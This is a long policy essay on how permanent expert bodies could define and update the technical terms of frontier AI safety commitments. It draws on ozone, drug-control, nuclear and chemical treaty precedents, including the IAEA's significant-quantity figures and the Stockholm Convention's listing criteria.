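# Designing standing technical bodies to keep frontier AI commitments precise

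## What frontier AI commitments promise and how their terms lose meaning

A frontier AI commitment is a promise by a company or a state about how it will develop or use frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of these promises are voluntary, though a few have acquired legal force. Many are what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments," in which a developer promises to put certain protections in place before continuing, or to stop, if a model turns out to have some dangerous ability. These commitments depend heavily on how well the parties have described the ability. Governments and companies can agree on a phrase like "severe risk" fairly easily and still be unable to tell, two years later, whether a particular model poses one.

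### The Seoul commitments

The best-known promises of this kind are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, along with Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that four more companies joined later.

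The core of the agreement, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is each company's promise to set out thresholds, the points at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company also promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds. Each was to publish its thresholds in its own policy document, called a safety framework, before the next summit in France in early 2025. A company could base its thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model, but whatever their basis, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

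A day later, twenty-seven states and the European Union made a parallel promise to develop shared risk thresholds and have proposals ready for the French summit, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They named two AI abilities that could pose severe risks: helping non-state actors to acquire chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight.

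By December 2025, only twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The number was still twelve when Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the frameworks in *Silent Revision*. Companies have nevertheless kept making new voluntary promises. Six signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, several developers agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

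The frameworks have started to matter in law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give regulators a framework. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It is therefore hard to show that a developer has violated a vague framework.

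### From harm to a number

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of limit on frontier AI: risk, capability and compute thresholds. A risk threshold specifies how much harm, at what probability, is too much. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold specifies what an AI system can do before its developer must add stronger safeguards or halt. A compute threshold specifies how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) can be used to train a model before extra duties apply. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP.

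Biological misuse shows how these limits connect. The harm that people care about is deaths from an attack with a dangerous pathogen. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm per year as

N × P × H

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and H the harm from a success. A risk threshold would put a ceiling on the amount that AI adds to this product.

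Nobody can observe that amount directly, so the next step is to identify which model ability would push it over the ceiling. OpenAI's framework, for example, refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known biological threat. Somebody then has to decide what evidence would show that a model has this ability. An indicator is a specified test result that serves as that evidence. One candidate is a score on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, on which the best models in mid-2026 scored about 52% and human experts about 22%. Training compute comes last. It is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and a regulator can learn it before anyone has tested the model.

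Something gets lost at every link. Take the step from a test result back to harm. Anterola and colleagues break a biological attack into six stages, from planning through acquisition, enhancement, formulation and delivery to evading detection, and P is the product of the chances of getting through each one:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises an amateur's chance of getting through the planning stage from 0.3 to 0.9, while the chance of getting through all five other stages stays at 0.001. The overall chance of success triples, from 3 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. The term "meaningful assistance" is compatible with either a rule against tripling the risk, which this model would break, or a rule capping the chance of success at one in a thousand, which it would meet.

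The tests also cover the stages unevenly. They mostly measure planning and parts of enhancement, and none of the candidates that Anterola and colleagues reviewed measures delivery specifically. Physical obstacles at the later stages offer some reassurance, but Anterola and colleagues expect laboratory automation to weaken them. They conclude that the evidence on biology is too thin to support a numerical limit, but they were willing to propose one for cyberattacks because there are many past incidents to learn from.

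Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, capability thresholds to trigger safeguards, and risk thresholds to help decide where to set the capability thresholds. This seems right, but an agreement then needs someone to keep the three consistent, since a change in any of them can leave the others applying to the wrong models.

### How a term loses meaning

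Some terms were never defined. The signatories of the Seoul commitments, for example, left each company to define "severe" and "intolerable" for itself. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, every company got less than 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, often because it had used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. That benchmark is demanding for so young a field, but governments did no better at their part of the task. States had promised proposals for the French summit, yet nearly a year after it, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no authoritative, generally accepted set of thresholds.

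Even a precise term can stop covering the models it was written for as the technology changes. A limit of 10²⁵ operations still means exactly what it did when legislators wrote it, but better training methods let developers get more out of each operation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry's own association, acknowledges that developers may be able to build high-risk systems with less compute than people had believed. Drafters can try to avoid this problem with relative wording, as they did at Seoul, where "frontier AI" covers models that match or exceed "the most advanced models" at the time. That definition stays current, but a model that was dangerous enough to regulate last year drops out of it once newer models overtake it, even though the older model can do everything it could do before.

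The party that made a promise can also rewrite it. Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Zhu found that a later version dropped the figure and the base years, leaving "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In its announcement, the company described its capability levels as "sharpened". It is hard to see how an outsider would check the new wording, though they could have tried to check the old one.

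Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Counting the 173 new commitments as material changes lowers that share to just under half. Companies gave some explanation for eight of the revisions, but a reader relying only on those explanations could not have fully identified 64% of the changes in those revisions. For about half of that 64%, the company had named the general kind of change. Language models did much of the coding and no other person repeated it independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, especially for which changes count as announced, and less so for the direction of change.

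Revising a commitment does not in itself break it. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided they explained the changes publicly, and there are decent reasons to want that freedom. Microsoft, for example, defends qualitative thresholds because the science of assessing these risks is still young. A company that set a numerical threshold in 2024 may well have chosen the wrong number. The difficulty is that the company that makes the promise also defines its terms and can rewrite them. An agreement among several parties needs a way to make its terms precise, and to revise them as the technology changes, without leaving each party to do so alone.

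### What a standing technical body is

Some treaties give this work to a standing technical body, a permanent group of experts with a mandate to define, measure, advise on or change an agreement's technical terms. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has expert panels of this kind.

Such a body differs from even a good expert report. The International AI Safety Report gives governments a common account of the science and appears in regular editions, but its writers have no mandate to settle what a word means in anyone's commitment. A one-off report's authors also disperse, so nobody is responsible for noticing when a definition is out of date.

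An inspectorate checks whether the parties are complying. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes one for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Inspectors need a definition of what they are looking for before they arrive. One institution could both write the definitions and check compliance (Belfield's agency would also develop the safeguards that it monitors), but the two jobs call for different powers and probably different people. Courts decide what a term meant in a particular case after a dispute has arisen, and they do not normally run tests or propose new limits.

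Experts cannot decide on their own authority how much risk of mass death is tolerable in exchange for the benefits of AI. This is a question of values, as participants stressed in the expert discussion behind the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and putting a number on the answer can hide that. Once the parties have chosen a level of risk, working out which capability and which test result correspond to it is much closer to a technical question.

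The designer of a technical body for frontier AI first has to decide how much authority to give it, from advice that the parties may ignore to decisions that bind them. The next steps are to choose how the body will turn broad phrases into measurable terms, for which older treaties offer precedents, and to write the capability thresholds. The body needs measurements that show whether a model has crossed a threshold, a way to keep compute thresholds up to date as the technology changes, and a procedure for changing a threshold without reopening the whole agreement. AI companies hold much of the necessary knowledge, so the designer has to bring in industry experts without letting them set the rules. Parties will disagree about meanings and sometimes block decisions, so the body also needs procedures for handling disputes and deadlock. The designer can then compare the design with existing bodies,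 such as the EU's scientific panel on AI.

### An example clause

Suppose that a group of parties adopts the following invented clause:

> No party shall, without agreed safeguards, develop AI that can automate AI research.

It reads clearly enough. It is also harder to pin down than a clause on biological weapons, because the chain has no obvious first link. Anterola and colleagues observe that automated AI research leads to no one particular harm, though it could make several others worse, including the loss of human control over AI systems. A drafter cannot simply start from a number of deaths and work backwards. Almost every word raises a question:

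- "Party": does the clause bind states or companies? If it binds states, is a government in breach when a laboratory on its territory goes ahead without telling it?
- "Agreed safeguards": who has to agree to them, and must they do so before training starts or only before anyone uses the model? What happens if the parties agree on a safeguard that later fails?
- "Develop": does this begin with planning, with the first day of training, or when the developer first runs the finished model? Does a company develop such an AI if it adds new tools to a model it already has?
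- "AI": is the subject a single model, or a model together with its software tools and a thousand copies of itself working as a team?
- "Can": does one success in a hundred attempts count? How much money and computing power may the tester spend to obtain it, and what if the developer has trained the model to refuse?
- "Automate": must the AI do all of the work, or most of it, or enough to double the pace? Has it automated a task if a person still checks the result?
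- "AI research": does this mean writing code and running experiments, or also choosing which experiments are worth running? Does designing better chips count?

The answers also depend on one another. The clause might forbid ordinary coding assistants if "can" covers one lucky success and "automate" covers one routine task. But if "can" means "can reliably" and "automate" means doing every task with no human involved, a developer could get most of the way to a fully automated laboratory before the clause applied.

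## How much authority to give the body

Someone has to answer the questions that a clause like this one leaves open, and the parties need to agree beforehand on what happens when some of them dislike the answers. They could treat the answers as advice they are free to ignore. They could give them legal weight, accepting the experts' factual findings but deciding for themselves how to respond. Or they could let the experts change the rules directly. Treaties on the ozone layer and on drugs have used advice and legally weighted findings for decades. A body of experts with the power to rewrite limits on frontier AI exists only in a draft treaty.

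### Advice: the ozone panel

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises the parties to the Montreal Protocol on technical options, such as what could replace a harmful chemical and what the switch would cost. Its legal basis is Article 6 of the treaty, which the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* reproduces for new delegates. The parties must assess the treaty's controls at least every four years "on the basis of available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information", and must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. The panels only report to the parties, who make the assessment themselves. But because the parties must convene the panels, a single government probably can't prevent a report on a chemical it would rather not hear about.

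TEAP had 19 members in 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026). It oversees five Technical Options Committees of 14 to 38 members each, which cover foams, fire suppression, refrigeration, medical and chemical uses, and the fumigant methyl bromide. More than 150 experts volunteer in all, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), a report on the parties' talks that July. TEAP and its two sister panels, on atmospheric science and environmental effects, have completed nine four-yearly assessments since 1991 and are due to finish the tenth at the end of 2026. TEAP also writes yearly progress reports and does other technical tasks the parties set. The three panels' meetings cost only about $340,000 in 2025, equal to 6% of the treaty's trust fund spending, partly because Danfoss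 and Midea, which make cooling equipment, hosted the refrigeration committee for free.

The parties gave TEAP a narrow mandate. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, it "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy", and it does not judge national plans. It can make technical recommendations when the parties ask for them. Governments nominate TEAP's members, and the parties jointly appoint them for up to four years at a time. Members cannot represent a government while they serve. The experts write their reports by consensus and must record minority views. TEAP must pass on its committees' final reports without changing their substance, though it can attach comments.

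Advice of this kind works well when nobody has much to lose. In July 2026, a committee reported that steam plasma arc, a method of destroying unwanted refrigerants, was a distinct technology that the parties might wish to approve, and they approved it in November.

Halon 1301 has gone less smoothly. Aircraft rely on this gas to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. The fire suppression committee expects supplies to run out around 2035, give or take four years, while aircraft designs now in production will need the gas for at least another 50 years. Governments expressed concern and closed the agenda item, though they can return to it in 2027. It isn't obvious what they should have decided, since the industry has no agreed replacement, but TEAP could only repeat the warning.

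TEAP's funding estimates show the limits of advice more clearly. Every three years TEAP estimates how much developing countries will need from a shared fund to comply with the treaty. In May 2026 it put the figure for 2027–2029 at $1.282–1.755 billion. Donors objected, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded, and the United States called the scenarios "maximalist". TEAP acknowledged that it had been optimistic in assuming that 19 countries would ratify the treaty's newest amendment. It had also calculated from baseline figures instead of actual consumption, as the parties had instructed. After the parties asked for a revision, TEAP lowered its estimate to $1.230–1.692 billion, which allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported as negotiations opened in November.

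The parties settled on $695 million, of which $335 million was unspent money from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The $695 million is 57% of the low end of TEAP's range. The donors may have been right, since much of the money from the previous round was left unspent. But TEAP couldn't make them say which of its assumptions they rejected, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of the gap came from technical disagreement and how much from unwillingness to pay.

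TEAP does not control its own structure either. In 2023 the parties asked it for options for reorganising its work, and in July 2026 they were still debating whether to split the committee on medical and chemical uses. The United Kingdom pointed out that the discussion went back to the parties' 22nd meeting, in 2010. TEAP admitted that asking the committees whether they needed restructuring might have produced biased answers. In November the parties restructured the medical and chemicals committee, cut the regular reports of the methyl bromide and foams committees to one every two years, and reduced how often some groups meet in person.

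This would be far too slow for frontier AI, where a new kind of system can appear and spread between two such meetings. TEAP's task forces look like a better model. TEAP can set one up to answer a specific request, bring in outside experts and dissolve it afterwards, and it needs a decision from the parties only if the task force lasts more than a year.

An advisory body appeals to states mainly because they can agree to it without giving anything up. Its experts can also be fairly frank because their advice has no automatic consequences. But its influence depends heavily on who receives the advice. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels advise parties that can tighten existing limits by adjustment, which binds all of them without new ratification. An identical panel attached to a voluntary accord among AI companies would advise companies that have no such power over one another.

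### Findings with legal weight: drug control

The UN drug treaties give experts somewhat more authority than this. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances covers drugs such as LSD, amphetamines and benzodiazepines. Before governments can add a drug to the convention's control lists, the World Health Organization (WHO) has to assess it. The WHO relies on its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a group of independent specialists who review whether the drug causes dependence, how much harm its abuse does and how useful it is as a medicine. The WHO then sends an assessment and a recommendation to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, where 53 governments vote.

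Article 2 of the convention makes the WHO's assessments "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but not its recommendations about whether and how strictly to control a drug. The Commission "may" add the drug to a list, and it can weigh economic, social, legal, administrative and other factors when it decides. Once the WHO has found that a drug causes dependence, a government has no standing to dispute the finding in the Commission, but it can still vote against control because, for example, it doubts that police could enforce the ban. Any change also needs the support of two-thirds of the members, or 36 of the 53.

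A dispute over ketamine strained this arrangement somewhat. People abuse the drug, but the WHO advised against international control because it is an important anaesthetic, especially in poorer countries. China still asked the Commission to control it. In 2015 the Commission postponed the decision, and ketamine stayed off the lists.

The best-known clash between experts and politicians was over cannabis, in December 2020. It arose under an older treaty, the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, which does not contain the word "determinative". Under that treaty, the Commission may change a listing "in accordance with the recommendation" of the WHO. On the usual reading, governments can accept or reject a WHO proposal but cannot substitute their own.

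Cannabis was then on two of the treaty's lists: Schedule I, which carries the standard controls, and Schedule IV, which is for especially dangerous drugs with little medical value, such as heroin. The expert committee had concluded that cannabis did not belong in Schedule IV and had recommended keeping it only in Schedule I. The Commission agreed by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. It rejected the other cannabis recommendations it voted on that day. Only six members supported exempting certain preparations of cannabidiol, a non-intoxicating compound in cannabis.

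Some opponents argued that the change would make cannabis look safer than it is. A government could believe this about the public's reaction and still accept everything the committee had found about the drug, so the vote doesn't establish that 25 governments rejected the science. The narrow margin suggests that expert findings leave a lot undecided. The Commission's membership rotates, so a slightly different set of governments might have produced the opposite result. Under the 1971 convention's two-thirds rule, 27 votes would have been nine too few.

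For frontier AI, the equivalent would be a body that can conclusively find that a model has met an indicator. A party could still argue for an exemption or a delay, but it would have to give a reason other than doubt about the test. This seems better than a body that only gives advice, because much of the TEAP funding dispute was about assumptions that nobody had the authority to settle.

However, binding findings give governments more reason to fight over who sits on the committee and what it studies. The process can also be slow. The WHO sent its cannabis recommendations in January 2019, and the Commission voted on them nearly two years later. A conclusive finding about an AI model would be of little use if the Commission's equivalent took that long to act on it.

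### Power to decide: a draft AI treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above a compute threshold, put smaller ones under supervision and restrict research that makes training more efficient. They acknowledge that there is currently no political will for it.

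The draft creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and approves inspections of suspected sites. The Technical Body does most of the remaining work. Its divisions track chips, check how their owners use them, classify research as controlled or banned, and handle intelligence the parties pass on. The Council appoints the Technical Body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them.

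The body has considerable power over daily business. It keeps a list of the only training techniques that developers of supervised models may use, and it approves transfers of AI chips. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities, it can order a pause in a training run or in a whole class of them. Parties must switch off AI hardware when the body concludes that it cannot verify what the hardware is doing.

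The body also proposes changes to the treaty's technical definitions. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP limits, the size at which a group of chips needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Each Council member can veto this approval, as well as the Technical Body's decisions in general.

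Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for this arrangement. The first is that AI moves quickly, so the experts need to be able to act before governments have finished deliberating. The second is that no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China, and neither would join one that went against its security interests. They also want few members on the Council, because a change is easier to make when fewer members have to consent. They are right about the arithmetic. If each member independently approved 80% of proposals (an invented figure), a council of two would pass 64% of them and a council of five only 33%. But rivals are unlikely to decide independently. A change that hurts one will often help the other, so even two members may agree on very little.

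A veto held by two rivals may leave the body little real power. Suppose the Director-General learns of a training method that gets far more out of each operation, and lowers the compute limit the same day. An American company has to stop a run that was legal that morning. The US government then withholds its approval, and on the thirty-first day the old limit returns. The US government might not need to wait that long, because the draft does not clearly exempt emergency changes from the general veto. The draft also leaves unclear whether the Director-General could issue the same change again.

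The body can therefore delay a determined United States or China by at most a month. Even that delay is useful, because the other government would see that its rival had blocked a measure the Director-General considered urgent and might start preparing for the worst, which gives both a reason to use the veto sparingly. Ordinary decisions also stand unless a member strikes them down, and most chip transfers won't be worth a diplomatic quarrel. The body has much more power over countries outside the Council, which have no veto, so a company in France or India would face something close to a regulator. Those countries may reasonably ask why they should sign.

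A bigger problem is that deadlock favours whoever wants a looser compute limit. A limit on warships stays as strict as it was when the Council blocks a change, but a fixed compute limit weakens as training methods improve, so that side only has to prevent agreement. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this weakening, but the emergency power exists for the cases where they fail. One remedy would be to reverse the default, so that an emergency tightening stays in force until both members vote to lift it. Each government would then have to trust a Director-General whom it apparently could not dismiss alone, since the draft requires consensus for the Council's own initiatives. It is far from clear that either would accept this.

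### Where the technical questions stop

Some questions are clearly technical, such as what a model scored on a test, how much compute was used to train it, and how often the test gives a wrong answer. Most decisions also depend on how much risk the parties choose to accept, and a little algebra helps separate that choice from the technical questions.

Suppose that, after testing, there is a probability p that a model can automate AI research. Let M be the cost of letting such a model through and F the cost of halting a harmless one. Assuming that a halt would prevent the harm, halting has the lower expected cost when

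p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

A party that considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as a false alarm should want a halt whenever p, the probability that the danger is real, is above 1%. A party that considers it nine times as bad should want a halt only when p is above 10%. If the experts put p at 5%, these two parties will disagree about the halt even though they agree about every fact. Estimating p is the experts' job. How much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm is also partly a forecast, but it depends mostly on what people value, such as how they weigh a delayed medicine against a small chance of catastrophe.

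The boundary is hard to hold in practice because an expert who reports that a model "has crossed the threshold" has already relied on some such ratio, perhaps without noticing. Scher and colleagues are open about theirs. They write that nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model, and that they set the limit low because setting it too high could be disastrous. Someone with the same evidence who cared more about the lost benefits would choose a higher limit. The drug treaties make this kind of judgment part of the experts' task. Before recommending control under the 1971 convention, the WHO has to find that a drug's abuse creates a problem "warranting" it, which is not a purely medical question.

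TEAP's strict mandate has not solved this either. In July 2026 TEAP told the parties that the public wrongly treats all PFAS, a large family of fluorine chemicals, as equally harmful, and it called for governments to align their regulations more closely. When the European Union questioned this, TEAP replied that it is always "policy neutral". It may well have been right about the chemistry, but a call to align regulations is a policy recommendation. At the same meeting, the refrigeration committee was, if anything, too reluctant to give advice. When the European Union asked about the trade-offs between a refrigerant's safety, price and environmental impact, the committee said that these were for manufacturers to address and that it had no recommendation. That answer respects the mandate but gives little help to a government that has to regulate those manufacturers.

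All of this is a reason to vary the body's authority by question. Its findings about tests and compute could be conclusive, as the WHO's medical findings are. It could have a temporary power to tighten a limit when new evidence shows that the limit no longer provides the level of safety the parties chose. The parties would still choose that level, and with it the ratio of M to F.

Governments will often fail to agree on a ratio. The body can then report the results for several ratios, so that governments have to argue publicly about which to use. Similarly, when the parties to the Montreal Protocol disliked TEAP's funding estimate, they told it which assumptions to vary, and it recalculated the estimate.

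## How treaty bodies turn a broad phrase into a measurable term

Whatever authority the parties give a technical body, one of its first jobs is usually to define a phrase that the negotiators left vague. Nuclear and chemical treaties contain several such phrases, and officials now apply each one through a list or a number. Some of these terms took a few years to settle, and one took almost seventeen. The time a term took to settle is little guide to its quality. The figure that has lasted longest without change is also the hardest to defend on technical grounds.

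### The trigger list for nuclear exports

Under Article III.2 of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, parties may supply certain equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only if the nuclear material it handles is under safeguards, the system of accounts and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared for the processing, use or production of special fissionable ...". Special fissionable material mostly means plutonium and enriched uranium.

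The treaty does not specify which equipment that is. A pump for an enrichment plant can look a lot like a pump for a chemical works. An exporter that considers its pump ordinary can sell it without conditions and take business from a more cautious competitor.

To deal with this, fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, they wanted a common definition and export conditions that would keep commercial competition fair. They wrote a list instead of a better definition. It names materials and equipment, such as reactors and plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, whose export "triggers" a demand for safeguards. The states published the list six years after the treaty opened for signature.

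The first list was still vague in places, and its entry for enrichment equipment largely repeated the treaty's own phrase. The committee has since added a lot of detail, including four modifications in a 1990 revision that VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* attributes to developments in nuclear technology. The list is fairly easy to change because the treaty neither created the committee nor mentions it. Each member government writes to the IAEA to say how it will now treat the items, and the IAEA's *INFCIRC/209/Rev. 1* reproduces the standard letter. Because the arrangement is informal, the list commits only the governments that send the letters. The Zangger Committee now has 39 members, including all five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises.

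The list has worked well for the goods it was meant to cover. Its entries are examples, so the treaty can cover a new kind of machine before anyone has listed it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says "especially designed or prepared" is still the fundamental test.

But neither the list nor the phrase covers ordinary industrial goods. Iraq bought a lot of general-purpose machinery for its secret weapons programme in the 1980s, and in 1992 another body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, adopted a list for goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. The Zangger Committee could not have closed this gap by interpretation, since a machine tool designed for car factories is plainly not "especially designed" for making plutonium. An AI commitment that covered only models "designed for" cyberattacks would have the same gap. A general coding model could be better at attacks than any model built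 for them, and a technical body could not bring it under the commitment by interpreting "designed for".

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement for the treaty's parties states its objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". It does not specify what quantity is significant or what counts as timely. Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that an advisory group of safeguards experts had the task of putting numbers on these words. The group split the objective into four parameters: how much missing material matters, how soon inspectors should detect the loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they may raise a false alarm.

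The group took several years to propose values, which it sent to the agency in 1977. It defined a "significant quantity" as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). The group described these values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ...". The amount includes an allowance for material lost during manufacture. The figures go back to a 1967 United Nations document and assume a country is building its first weapon. The Nagasaki bomb reportedly contained 6.1 kg of plutonium, so the allowance is about 2 kg if that was the starting point.

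Cochran and Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (1995) that the values were about eight times too high, and proposed 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. American designers had tested weapons with much less material than the Nagasaki bomb by 1951, and much of the relevant knowledge had since become public. Safeguards also apply to countries with advanced nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany, so it makes little sense to assume that a bomb's designers would be beginners. A government could also take a little material from each of several sites, which is a reason to set the figure below the amount needed for one weapon.

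An example of theirs shows what depends on the number. A fuel plant handles about 700 kg of plutonium a year, and each year about 15 kg more goes in than comes out. The operator says that the missing plutonium is stuck in the equipment. Instruments can measure the stuck material to within about 10%, so after t years the uncertainty, in kilograms, is

0.1 × 15 × t = 1.5t

This reaches 8 kg after five years and four months. It would reach a limit of 1 kg in eight months. Once the limit is reached, inspectors would have to ask the operator to shut the plant and clean it out, since someone could have removed a significant quantity without the measurements showing it.

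The agency gave two different answers. In August 1994 its spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had known for some time that the estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said, adding that they "set the benchmarks". He estimated that lower figures could easily double the $68 million a year that inspections then cost. Three weeks later Bruno Pellaud, the head of the safeguards department, replied formally to Cochran and Paine. He wrote that repeated reviews had covered the mass and type of material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and had not produced enough reason to change the values. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, so 8 kg is not a cutoff for detection.

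That last point is true of detection, but the number still determines how hard inspectors look. Other specialists disagreed about how far the number should fall. The physicist Richard Garwin favoured 4 kg or somewhat less for plutonium. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, accepted that expert designers could manage with less material but doubted that terrorists could. He said it would be a "self-deluding mistake" to announce a lower standard. An executive in the plutonium fuel business suspected that the real aim was to shut the industry down.

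Cochran and Paine were probably right about the physics, given how much the agency's own spokesman conceded. Whether inspectors should work to a limit of 1 kg also depends on what the extra inspections would cost and what else the money could buy. The main problem with the 8 kg figure is that it looks like an estimate of how much material a bomb needs, but it also reflects how much inspection the member states are willing to pay for, and nobody can tell from the figure how much each consideration contributed.

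The values have not changed. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, its inspectors would need to visit about twice as often. Because the agency is chronically short of money, any change is a political fight. The old figures remain in daily use. An IAEA (2025) report on Iran, for example, cites the goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

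People also misread the number. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called it "the minimum amount" in a 2020 interview, which Moore says is a common mistake. Iran's envoy replied that the term had "no status in the IAEA legal documents", as reported in Tasnim's *Envoy Dismisses IAEA Chief's Comments on Iran Nuclear Program* (2020). The envoy was about half right, because the number came from an advisory group that was careful not to call it a requirement, but the phrase "significant quantities" is in the standard safeguards agreement.

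The 20% enrichment threshold has also been challenged. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 at or above the threshold and 75 kg below it. That is equivalent to 125 kg of uranium at exactly 20% enrichment, but about 375 kg just under 20%. In the rules Cochran described in 2005, the goal for detecting a loss was also one month at or above the threshold and one year below it.

Many planned small reactors would use fuel enriched to between 10% and 20%, and a paper in *Science* argued that this fuel could be used directly in weapons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024). In January 2025 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons said it was finalising plans to commission a study of the risk, as IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reported. Developers understandably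 chose fuel just under the 20% limit that regulators set, but that is where an error in the limit would matter most.

A sliding scale would avoid the jump. The IAEA already has one for other purposes, called the "effective kilogram". The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) explains it as the weight of the uranium multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so 100 kg at 20% counts as 4 effective kilograms and 100 kg at 19.9% counts as 3.96.

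### Persistent chemicals: numbers, then judgement

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts "persistent organic pollutants", chemicals that last a long time, build up in living things, travel far from where people release them and cause harm. It began with twelve chemicals, including DDT, and the negotiators wanted a way to add others. The treaty itself contains the numerical criteria for doing so. Government experts drafted most of these criteria in two meetings in 1998 and 1999, before the treaty was adopted.

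Annex D of the Stockholm Convention counts a chemical as persistent if its half-life, the time in which half of it breaks down, is longer than two months in water or six months in soil or sediment. For build-up in living things, the usual measure is the bioconcentration factor, the concentration in a fish or other aquatic animal divided by the concentration in the surrounding water. WWF's *Stockholm Convention* gives the limit as 5,000. A chemical within these limits can still meet the persistence test if other evidence shows that it is "otherwise sufficiently persistent", or the build-up test if, for example, it builds up strongly in other species.

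Any party can nominate a chemical. A review committee of 31 experts then screens it against Annex D. If the chemical passes, the committee collects further evidence from governments and observers and writes a risk profile (Centre for Science and Environment, *How does the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC) review chemicals?*). In the profile, the committee has to judge whether the chemical's spread is likely to cause enough harm to warrant global action, with no numerical pass mark. Under the treaty, it may not stop the review merely because the science is uncertain.

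PFHxS, a fluorine chemical used in firefighting foam and stain-resistant carpets, shows why the treaty needs both stages. Norway nominated it in 2017. The committee couldn't get a reliable half-life for it in water or soil, because it hardly broke down in any test. It passed under the alternative wording, supported by evidence on closely related chemicals.

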